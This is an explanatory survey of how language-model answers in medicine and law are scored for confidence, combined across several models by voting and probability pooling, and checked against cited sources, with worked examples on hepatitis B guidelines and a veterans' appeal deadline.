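# Combining Model Beliefs and Checking Cited Evidence: Trust in Language Model Answers in Medicine and Law

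## What counts as a belief, as evidence and as trust

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and doctors, patients, lawyers and people who cannot afford a lawyer ask them medical and legal questions. The answers read well even when they are wrong, so researchers have developed two kinds of check. One estimates how likely an answer is to be right, often by combining several answers to the same question from one model, several models or several people. The other examines the sources that come with the answer. It is still unclear whether either kind of check makes answers more reliable and whether people then trust the right ones.

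The World Health Organization updated its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B in 2024, and for some patients the two versions lead to different treatment. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes how researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on five such cases a few days after the new guideline came out. Seven physicians rated the model's recommendations. The recommendations' coherence with the 2024 guideline was 51% when the model answered from memory and 91% when it was given the guideline's text.

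The legal example comes from *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026). Someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who believes the answer on day 35 may give up an appeal they could still file.

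A careful reader could check an answer by asking again, or by asking another model or a colleague, and could also open the cited source. Neither kind of check is safe alone. A model whose training text predates the 2024 guideline might give the outdated recommendation ten times out of ten. A reader who looks up the appellate rules will find the 30-day period where the citation points, but may miss relevant text on the next line.

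### Three ways to put a number on a belief

A belief estimate is a number for how likely an answer is to be right. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to get one. A researcher can ask the model to state a probability as a percentage. A researcher can also repeat the question and count the answers, so if 95 of 100 runs name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimate for that answer is 95%. If the software makes them available, a researcher can instead use the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's tokens (words or fragments of words). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth way, which maps the model's hedging phrases to numbers.

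The estimates can differ widely for the same answers. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. The models were weak, answering fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, but the gap makes it unclear which number reflects what a model "really" believes.

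Possibly none of them, Keeling and Street argue. A model picks its words by a weighted lottery, so a report of "75%" is only one of several reports that it could have produced. The share of agreeing samples depends on the settings of that lottery, above all on the temperature *T*. The model gives each token *k* a raw score *x*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

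If two candidate answers have raw scores that differ by 1, the model gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, though nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street regard a temperature of 1, typically the value used in training, as the least arbitrary choice. Even at that temperature, they know of no mechanism that guarantees a link between the spread of answers and an inner degree of confidence.

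Token probabilities have a different defect, which is that they are assigned to words, while beliefs are about propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing. "Probably" half affirms it, and there is no obvious way to add a 12% chance of "probably" to a 70% chance of "yes". Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer of five open models fixed and changed only what came before it. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not remove the difference.

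*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) adopts the view of the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein that no single verbal report can settle whether a model has a belief. They require, roughly, that the supposed beliefs be mostly true (accuracy), fit together (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and steer behaviour (use).

Recent results on whether models' beliefs are coherent and used in decisions are fairly encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening for chronic kidney disease, with 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, a bet at given odds or a choice under given penalties for error. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict responses they had held back. For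 highly capable models, it ranked those responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and in the best models a single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models shifted their decisions when the same choice was presented differently.

This greatly weakens the sceptical argument where strong models face yes-or-no questions. The beliefs can still be false, since a model can act with perfect consistency on an outdated view of hepatitis B. Smolin and Wilder also found that, in two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a case came from the reasoning the model happened to write before giving them. A stated belief therefore depends partly on the run, which is a reason to ask more than once. In practice, the value of a belief estimate depends on how it compares with a record of right and wrong answers.

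### Combining the estimates and scoring them

Aggregation is any rule that turns several answers or belief estimates into one. In self-consistency, one of the simplest rules, we sample one model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. Agreement is the share of samples or models that give that answer. If 13 of 20 samples give 60 days for the veterans' appeal and 7 give 30, self-consistency returns 60 days with an agreement of 65%. Other rules average probabilities or give better models more weight.

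Ten invented questions, with 20 samples each, are enough to show how researchers score such a signal. The appeal question is question G in this set.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Answer right? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right; here agreement plays the part of confidence. It averages 75%, while six answers in ten are right, so the signal is overconfident by 15 points. Because averages can hide errors that cancel out, researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence. The top five average 90% agreement and are right 80% of the time. The bottom five average 60% and are right 40% of the time. The gaps are 10 and 20 points,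 and their mean, 15, is the expected calibration error. (Kim and Kang use ten groups, but the arithmetic is the same.)

AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher agreement in 16 of them, for an AUROC of 67. Subtracting 15 points from every figure in the table lowers the calibration error to 5 but leaves the AUROC at 67. A signal that is uniformly too confident can be corrected with a record of past answers, but one that puts answers in the wrong order is much harder to correct.

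Deferral means passing the least certain answers to a human, so what matters is how the answers rank by certainty. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers. If a clinic sends questions F to J to a physician, coverage is 50%, and the model is right on four of the five questions it still answers, compared with six of ten before. The remaining error is on question B, and to defer it the clinic would have to defer everything except A.

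Other models might catch the error in B, depending on their error correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same questions. The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers cannot reveal the error. If this happened only on B, the floor here would be 10%. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, warn that health answers from separate systems may rest on overlapping sources, though they add that direct evidence of this in consumer health is limited.

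### What a source has to do

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built an example on four American guidelines about heart disease and diabetes. A model reads summaries of the guideline sections and selects the sections relevant to the question. The answering model then receives those sections in full, with an instruction to attach a short word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. Software checks that each quotation appears in the section, and another model judges whether it covers the claim.

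This checking is necessary because retrieval only makes the right text available to the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that an answer may depart from the retrieved documents and still include citations that look relevant.

Peng and Feng separate three successive questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the particular user and their purpose.

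A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, while a misattributed citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. Claim support is whether a cited passage substantiates all, part or none of a claim. It takes more work to judge, and Zhang and colleagues add a verdict for passages that contradict the claim. Checkers usually begin by splitting sentences into separate claims. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence about a genetic iron disorder that causes documented disease in 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women who carry it. The figures for men and women are separate claims, and a page might support one and omit the other. In law, a pinpoint citation names the exact page relied on, so the reader does not have to search a long judgment. Wu and colleagues also stress that support differs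 from correctness, because a claim can match its source when the source is wrong.

What counts as good, current authority depends on the field. In medicine it is largely a matter of degree. A large, careful trial outweighs a small one, new guidelines replace old ones, and evidence from one population may fit another badly. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, about 90% of the web addresses that five models cited were American, so they may be less suitable for patients elsewhere. GRADE, a widely used rating method, separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, and a model can lose that distinction while getting the content right. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, turned 59 European guideline statements on bowel endoscopy into short cases. GPT-5's advice matched 14 of the 15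 weak recommendations, but its wording was suitably cautious for only five.

Legal authority depends more on rank. A controlling statute binds a court whether or not the judge finds it wise, while a decision from another jurisdiction can at most persuade. For every consequential claim, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case, and whether the source is binding, persuasive, a dissent, a passing remark or overruled. Civil-law countries need different labels because codes, court decisions and scholarly commentary carry different formal weight there. In the veterans' case, the cited source exists and is on topic, but the citation fails because the rule does not govern a suit against a federal agency. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on 18 answers that they wrote themselves, which is enough to show that the labels pick out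 different failures but not to estimate how often real systems make them.

### Trustworthy and trusted

Trustworthiness is a property of the answer or of the system behind it. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, divide it into factuality, robustness, fairness, safety, explainability and calibration. Tests for several of these need clinicians as judges, but the clinicians grade the output, whether or not anyone believes it. Trust is something people give, and they can give it for poor reasons. Peng and Feng list fluency, a confident tone and apparent personal relevance among the cues that readers may mistake for good evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that readers often treat a citation as proof, so a source list can raise trust in an answer without making it more trustworthy.

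The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong, rather than simply trusting more or less. A lawyer who rejects a correct 60-day deadline fails at this, as does one who accepts an incorrect 30-day deadline. Chanda and colleagues, following a framework by Schemmer and co-workers, measure how well people follow good advice separately from how well they resist bad advice, because an average of the two can improve while people get worse at resisting bad advice.

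### What each kind of study can show

Theory can prove that a way of combining beliefs helps under stated conditions, such as independent errors, but whether a given group of models meets those conditions has to be tested. Experiments on models use questions with known answers, so they measure accuracy, calibration and AUROC directly. However, many of these questions come from exams or tidy invented cases, while a real client may leave out the fact that decides the matter. Citation audits show whether sources exist and support the claims, sometimes across thousands of claims, but they do not show whether the answer was right or whether anyone acted on it.

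Only studies with people can measure reliance. Chanda and colleagues observe that research on doctors who use models and on retrieval systems developed largely separately, so neither tested what a physician does after reading the cited evidence. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, judge the model's citations and then keep or change their answers. This design lets researchers observe people changing their minds, for good or bad reasons, although no patient's treatment depends on the outcome.

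Court and clinic records cover uses with real consequences, which experiments lack, but they are a selective sample. A fabricated case enters the record when a judge or an opponent looks it up and finds nothing, while few people count the filings in which a model helped and nothing went wrong. Such records can prove that a failure happens and give a minimum number of occurrences, but they cannot give a rate without a count of all uses.

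## Theory: when combining beliefs should help

Suppose a physician has no view on whether a patient should start treatment, so the prior probability is 50%, and asks three models. They give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%. Three standard rules for combining these give 70%, about 73% and about 95%. A clinic that acts at 90% would treat the patient only under the third rule. Which rule is right depends mainly on how much evidence the models share.

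### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

The linear average is the ordinary mean. Each report $p_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

With equal weights, the example gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70.

The other two rules work with odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The three reports become odds of 9, 1.5 and 1.5. The logarithmic pool, also known as the geometric pool, raises each to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

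$$O = \prod_i o_i^{\,w_i}$$

With equal weights this is the cube root of 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 20.25, which is 2.73, or a probability of 0.73. Multiplication of odds leaves out the root. It divides each report by the prior odds $o_0$, so that the prior counts only once:

$$O = o_0 \prod_i \frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

A prior of 50% means odds of 1, so the combined odds are 20.25, or a probability of 0.95. With a prior of 60%, the two reports of 0.6 would add no information, and the same rule would give a probability of 0.90.

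Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice between the last two rules depends on the information behind the reports. If the models all draw on the same evidence but read it differently, the logarithmic pool fits, because a second opinion adds no new evidence. Three reports of 0.6 then stay at 0.6. Multiplication fits if each model has private evidence, and three reports of 0.6 become 0.77 because three weak, separate reasons add up to a stronger one. Dietrich and List find a procedural justification for the linear average (roughly, that it gives everyone a fair say) but no epistemic one (that it gets closer to the truth).

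Language models usually fall between the two cases. They are trained on much of the same text, so 0.95 seems too high, but one model may have retrieved a document that the others lack.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared several rules for combining forecasts on 94 yes-or-no questions about events that came after the training data of all 15 models. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The linear average scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the logarithmic pool did worse than both. Extreme probabilities influence the logarithmic pool more than the linear average, which hurts when models are overconfident. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.4 and 0.4 have a linear average of 0.60 but a logarithmic pool of 0.78.

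Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so none of these simple rules made the panel useful. A regression that learned its weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, which is barely better. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were more independent (a rank correlation of 0.48), but the weights had almost no relation to a model's own accuracy (−0.08).

### Counting votes

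Models often give an answer without a probability. A majority vote returns the answer $s$ that the largest number of them chose, where $a_i$ is the answer of model $i$ and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_i [a_i = s]$$

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Its conditions, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists them, are that there are exactly two options, that everyone picks one, that all voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they vote independently. If each of $n$ voters (an odd number) is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

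$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and this rises towards 1 as the group grows. Voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% as a group of three and 90% as a group of nine. Below one half the theorem runs backwards. Voters who are each right 40% of the time fall to 35% and then 27%.

Under the same conditions, each vote multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$, so opposing votes cancel and only the margin $d$ matters:

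$$P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this to 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. The figure is the same for a split of 2–0 or 101–99. Agreement in the 8–6 case is only 57%, which is far too low as a belief estimate if the theorem's conditions hold.

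Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence across 39 sets of human judgments. They also prove that a large crowd's agreement can be calibrated only if the crowd is nearly perfect. For example, if independent voters are each right 70% of the time, agreement in a huge crowd settles at 70% while the majority is almost always right. On one set of 800 text pairs, the calibration error of the vote share was 17 points for human voters but only 1.5 points for a panel of 11 language models. The explanation for the panel's better calibration is worrying, because if models repeat each other's errors, their majority is less reliable than the theorem implies, which lowers its accuracy towards the vote share.

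The theorem's conditions fail for language models in several ways. Models that learned the 2015 hepatitis B guideline are more likely to be wrong than right about a patient whose treatment changed in 2024, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong about that patient. High average accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and that one question in five is misleading. A single model is right 78% of the time. A very large panel gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right 80% of the time.

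The two main conditions, independence and competence, are also in tension. Models fail together partly because some questions are hard. Looking at a single question removes that cause of dependence, but on a hard question each model's chance of being right may well be below one half. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) describes this tension as fundamental. It concludes that the infallibility of huge groups rests on unjustified premises, but that the modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds.

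*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof that correlation leaves an error that no number of voters can remove. In its set-up each model has a hidden score and errs when the score is low, and the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$. For two-option questions and models of accuracy $\alpha$, the error of an unlimited panel is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

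where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 6%.

Voting among models can work better when a question has more than two options. If each model is right only 40% of the time, the right answer can still get the most votes, provided the wrong answers are spread across the other options. But models may choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

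### How often models share an error

For two models, the arithmetic needs only their error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that each err on 20% of claims would both err on 4% of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise this to 8.8%. For any two models, the rate at which both err can't exceed the error rate of the better model.

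Choosing models from different developers may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts on claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model would help more.

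For a larger panel, a formula from survey statistics converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The mean correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

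Effective votes do not reveal how often a whole panel settles on one wrong answer, which is the shared-error floor. For that, Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, builds a small mathematical model from four numbers: the mean accuracy $a$, the error correlation $\rho$, the shared-misconception rate $s$ and the number of models $M$. Each question has its own level of difficulty, expressed as the chance $p$ that any one model gets it right. This chance varies between questions according to a Beta distribution, with mean $a$ and just enough spread to produce the correlation $\rho$. Given $p$, the models succeed or fail separately. A model that fails gives the popular wrong answer with probability $s$ and otherwise a wrong answer of its own. The floor is then

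$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

For three models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.6, $k$ is 2.33. The first model errs on 20% of questions, the second errs on 44% of those, and the third errs on 57% of the questions that the first two both get wrong. The first two factors multiply to 8.8%, which matches the formula for pairs, and all three multiply to 5.0%, the share of questions that all three models get wrong. They all give the popular wrong answer in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of those cases, so the floor is about 1.1%. With independent errors, the floor would be 0.2³ × 0.6³, or 0.17%. The correlation makes undetectable errors about six times as common, even though each model has the same accuracy in both cases.

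Liu tested the formula with four models from different developers on seven sets of questions. The assumption of a single popular wrong answer was too simple for multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, a broad-knowledge test with ten options, the formula predicted a floor of 41%, but the actual floor was 14%. Liu therefore allowed several popular wrong answers with shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and replaced $s^M$ with the sum of the $s_j^M$. The predictions in the table use this version.

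| Test | Subject | Panel accuracy, measured | Predicted | Shared-error floor, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 97.3% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad mathematics | 73.4% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
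| GPQA | graduate science | 36.9% | 38.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 45.8% | 46.1% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The formula was off by an average of 2.8 points for accuracy and 0.9 points for the floor. This is a good fit, but $a$ and $\rho$ came from the same questions used to test the formula. The test therefore supports the form of the model more than its ability to predict results in a new field. To use it in medicine or law, someone would first need a few hundred questions with known answers from that field.

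Liu says the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science, where models share misconceptions. The table only partly supports this, because olympiad mathematics has a higher floor than graduate science. The science figure is also uncertain because it rests on six of 198 questions. Liu found that in two of the six, the models were right and the grading was wrong. In a third, the models gave the expected quantity per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

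The 3% floor understates the risk for a user who trusts the panel only when it is unanimous. The four models all agreed on only 26 of the 198 science questions, and six of those 26 answers (23%) counted as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right 70% of the time. Such a user cannot improve these rates with a stricter threshold, because unanimity is already the strictest one.

Chen (2026) raises a deeper objection to any calculation that starts from correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves that these correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models might each get two of four questions wrong. If the first fails on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, then all three fail on question 1. If the third fails on 2 and 3 instead, at least one model gets each question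 right. Each model's error rate and the overlap between each pair are the same in both cases. The rate at which all models fail together matters because any rule that picks one of their answers fails whenever all of them are wrong.

The gap also shows up in data. Chen gave 330 competition problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems and counts every joint failure, whether or not the wrong answers match. Liu's formula is different from the one Chen tested, but it also reconstructs group failure from pairs. It seems a reasonable guide for small panels but may well be too optimistic for large ones.

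### When good answers and good confidence come apart

Suppose two panels answer the same ten questions. The first has 100% agreement on four questions and gets all four right. It has 50% agreement on the other six and gets three right. Its agreement is therefore perfectly calibrated, and it gets seven questions right in total. The second panel has 75% agreement on every question and gets nine right. Its agreement is 15 points too low, and because it is the same for right and wrong answers, it distinguishes them no better than guessing (an AUROC of 50). Someone who must act on every answer should choose the second panel, but someone who can pass doubtful cases to a colleague might prefer the first, which identifies four answers that need no check.

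Liu found such a contrast between repeated samples from one model and single answers from several models. On the AIME 2024 problems, panels of different models were 12 to 17 points more accurate than panels of samples when panel size and members' accuracy were held equal, but the AUROC of their agreement was 10 to 13 points lower. (Liu calls this worse calibration, although AUROC measures ranking.) A likely reason for the contrast is that samples from one model vary mostly where that model is uncertain, so their agreement closely tracks which questions it can answer. Its systematic errors recur in every sample, which limits accuracy. Error correlation averaged 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different developers. Different models can outvote one member's systematic error, but they also split on questions that some of them reliably answer correctly, so a divided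 vote is a less clear sign that the answer may be wrong.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the accuracy gain nearly vanished on AIME 2025 and GPQA. A model's agreement with itself across repeated samples is also not always a good sign that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, the largest model agreed with itself more than a smaller one did (89% against 82% on average) but was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

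Ding's results also cast doubt on Liu's science figures. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52% on GPQA in Ding's results, while Liu's panel of newer and larger models scored 37%. This suggests that Liu's question format or grading caused many right answers to be marked wrong.

### Rules that use accuracy and correlation

A plain majority vote gives a weak model as much say as a strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for questions with $K$ options when the accuracy $x_i$ of each model is known:

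$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.9 and disagrees with two models that each have an accuracy of 0.6 and give the same answer. With two options, the stronger model's answer has more weight (2.20 against 0.41 + 0.41). With ten options, the weaker pair's answer has more weight (2.60 + 2.60 against 4.39). Two models are unlikely to choose the same one of nine wrong options by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it is with two options.

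That reasoning requires the models to err independently and to spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. When models share a popular misconception, both conditions fail, and their agreement on the wrong answer is counted as strong evidence for it. When the conditions hold, the weighted vote beats every individual model unless one model's weight is at least as large as the others' combined weight, as in the two-option example.

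Voters' accuracy is often unknown, and the usual remedy is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It takes the majority answers as a first guess at the truth and estimates each voter's confusion matrix, a table of how often the voter gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It then uses these tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. A voter who usually disagrees with reliable voters gradually loses influence.

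Dawid–Skene also relies on voters' errors being independent given the correct answer. Three near-copies of one model will agree with each other, and the method can give them more weight as if their agreement were evidence of accuracy. Singer and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene probabilities are overconfident, whereas vote shares are underconfident. In Kohli's harder test with nine judges, neither Dawid–Skene nor accuracy weights closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with the correct answers available. *AGORA* (2026) notes that the method also has trouble where quality is a matter of degree, because it sorts items into separate classes.

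A second rule from Ai and colleagues uses how well the models' answers predict one another and doesn't require knowing any correct answers. It estimates how many votes each option would have received if, for each model, the other models had answered differently. It then picks the option whose actual votes exceed that estimate by the most. In their example, two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. Majority voting ties when both guesses are wrong, so with ties broken at random it is right seven times in eight. The new rule is always right because the two reliable models' answers predict each other, while the guesses don't help predict any other model's answer.

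Ai and colleagues prove that this rule gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does. The proof assumes that no model does worse than chance and that the models err independently, although an extension allows questions to vary in difficulty. In practice the gains were small. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, the rule raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.0%, and weighting models by their accuracy, estimated without an answer key, reached 90.4%. The best single model scored 91.0%.

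Such rules can learn only so much without an answer key, because models can predict each other's answers whether they share knowledge or a misconception. Newer methods try to represent the causes of shared error directly. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors, such as a preference for long or formal answers, that sway all the models when they act as judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts create dense dependence among models, which older methods for grouped voters do not fit.

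Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that models share, even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The check misses errors when models firmly and consistently believe the wrong claim.

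The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dangerous drug interaction is nine times as bad as an unnecessary check, a clinic should check whenever the probability of an interaction exceeds 10%, and a minority of votes may be enough to show that it does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to set such thresholds from the measured error patterns of 28 models. The method predicted losses on questions that were not used to fit it.

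### Pooling the evidence behind the beliefs

All these rules start from answers or probabilities. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should start from the evidence instead. In its example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the chance of heads at 0.3, so the average of their estimates is also 0.3. The paper's evidence-first method pools the tosses, which gives 33 heads in 110 if the two saw different tosses. If they saw some of the same tosses, the method subtracts the duplicates.

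The result is still 0.3, but the method makes a difference when new evidence arrives. Suppose both now watch ten more tosses, all heads. Using simple frequencies, Ahmed moves to 40/110, or 0.36, and Beatrice to 13/20, or 0.65. Their average is 0.51, while the pooled record is 43 heads in 120 tosses, or 0.36. The group overreacts when it averages because Beatrice's estimate counts as much as Ahmed's, even though hers is based on far fewer tosses. Babic and colleagues call the amount of evidence behind a probability its *resilience*, which averaging ignores.

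Overlapping evidence creates an even more basic problem. Two physicians start at 50%, and each reaches 80% after seeing a test result. If they saw the same result, the group should believe 80%. If they saw two independent results, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16, and the group should believe 94%. Both physicians report 80% in either case, so no formula that uses only their reports can be right in both. Averaging and the logarithmic pool are right in the first case, and multiplication is right in the second. Babic and colleagues show that their method reduces to multiplication when the signals are independent and the prior is uniform.

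For the hepatitis question, ten models that rely on the 2015 guideline together contribute one piece of evidence, however confident they are. An eleventh model, given the 2024 text, contributes the evidence that should decide the answer, but it would be outvoted ten to one. Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, make a similar point about three models that assess a therapy, one with access to current trial registers, one with training data that is two years old, and one with a database of drug interactions but no outcome reports. They argue that such models disagree because their sources differ, and that an average would hide this. Their method separates disagreement that a model could resolve from disagreement caused by information it lacks, but they have tested it only on two small invented scenarios.

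In practice, the evidence-first method requires somebody to see the evidence and know where it overlaps. Babic and colleagues accept that when nobody can see the evidence, their method provides a standard for judging a combined probability but not a way to produce one. The evidence is usually hidden when models answer from memory, because they cannot list the training documents behind a belief. Retrieval-augmented generation makes the method more feasible. If three models cite the same section of a guideline, a reader can count it once, though the models' interpretations of it may still share an error learned in training.

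## Experiments on a single model's confidence

The rules for combining beliefs depend on confidence estimates that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers have tested for this in individual models by comparing each model's stated probabilities, token probabilities and agreement across samples with its accuracy on questions with known answers. All of these signals usually give some information about whether an answer is right, but one that works well on one set of questions can be nearly useless on another.

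### Counting answers by meaning

Self-consistency is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions, because two samples agree if they pick the same letter. It is harder to apply to open questions, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a model answers "heart attack" in four of ten samples, "myocardial infarction" in three, "blood clot in the lung" in two and "acid reflux" in one. A program that compares the wording finds 40% agreement, but the first two answers name the same condition, so 70% of the samples actually agree.

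Semantic entropy deals with this by clustering the samples by meaning and then measuring how widely they spread over the clusters. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The clusters in the example hold seven, two and one samples, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy ranges from 0, when all ten samples have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten have different meanings, so lower entropy means higher confidence. Without the clustering, the entropy in the example would be 1.28, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

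Unlike agreement, entropy also reflects how the minority answers are distributed. A 7/3 split has an entropy of 0.61 and a 7/1/1/1 split has 0.94, though agreement is 70% in both. The result depends on how finely the clustering separates meanings, for instance whether "pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" count as one diagnosis. Some versions also weight the samples by their token probabilities.

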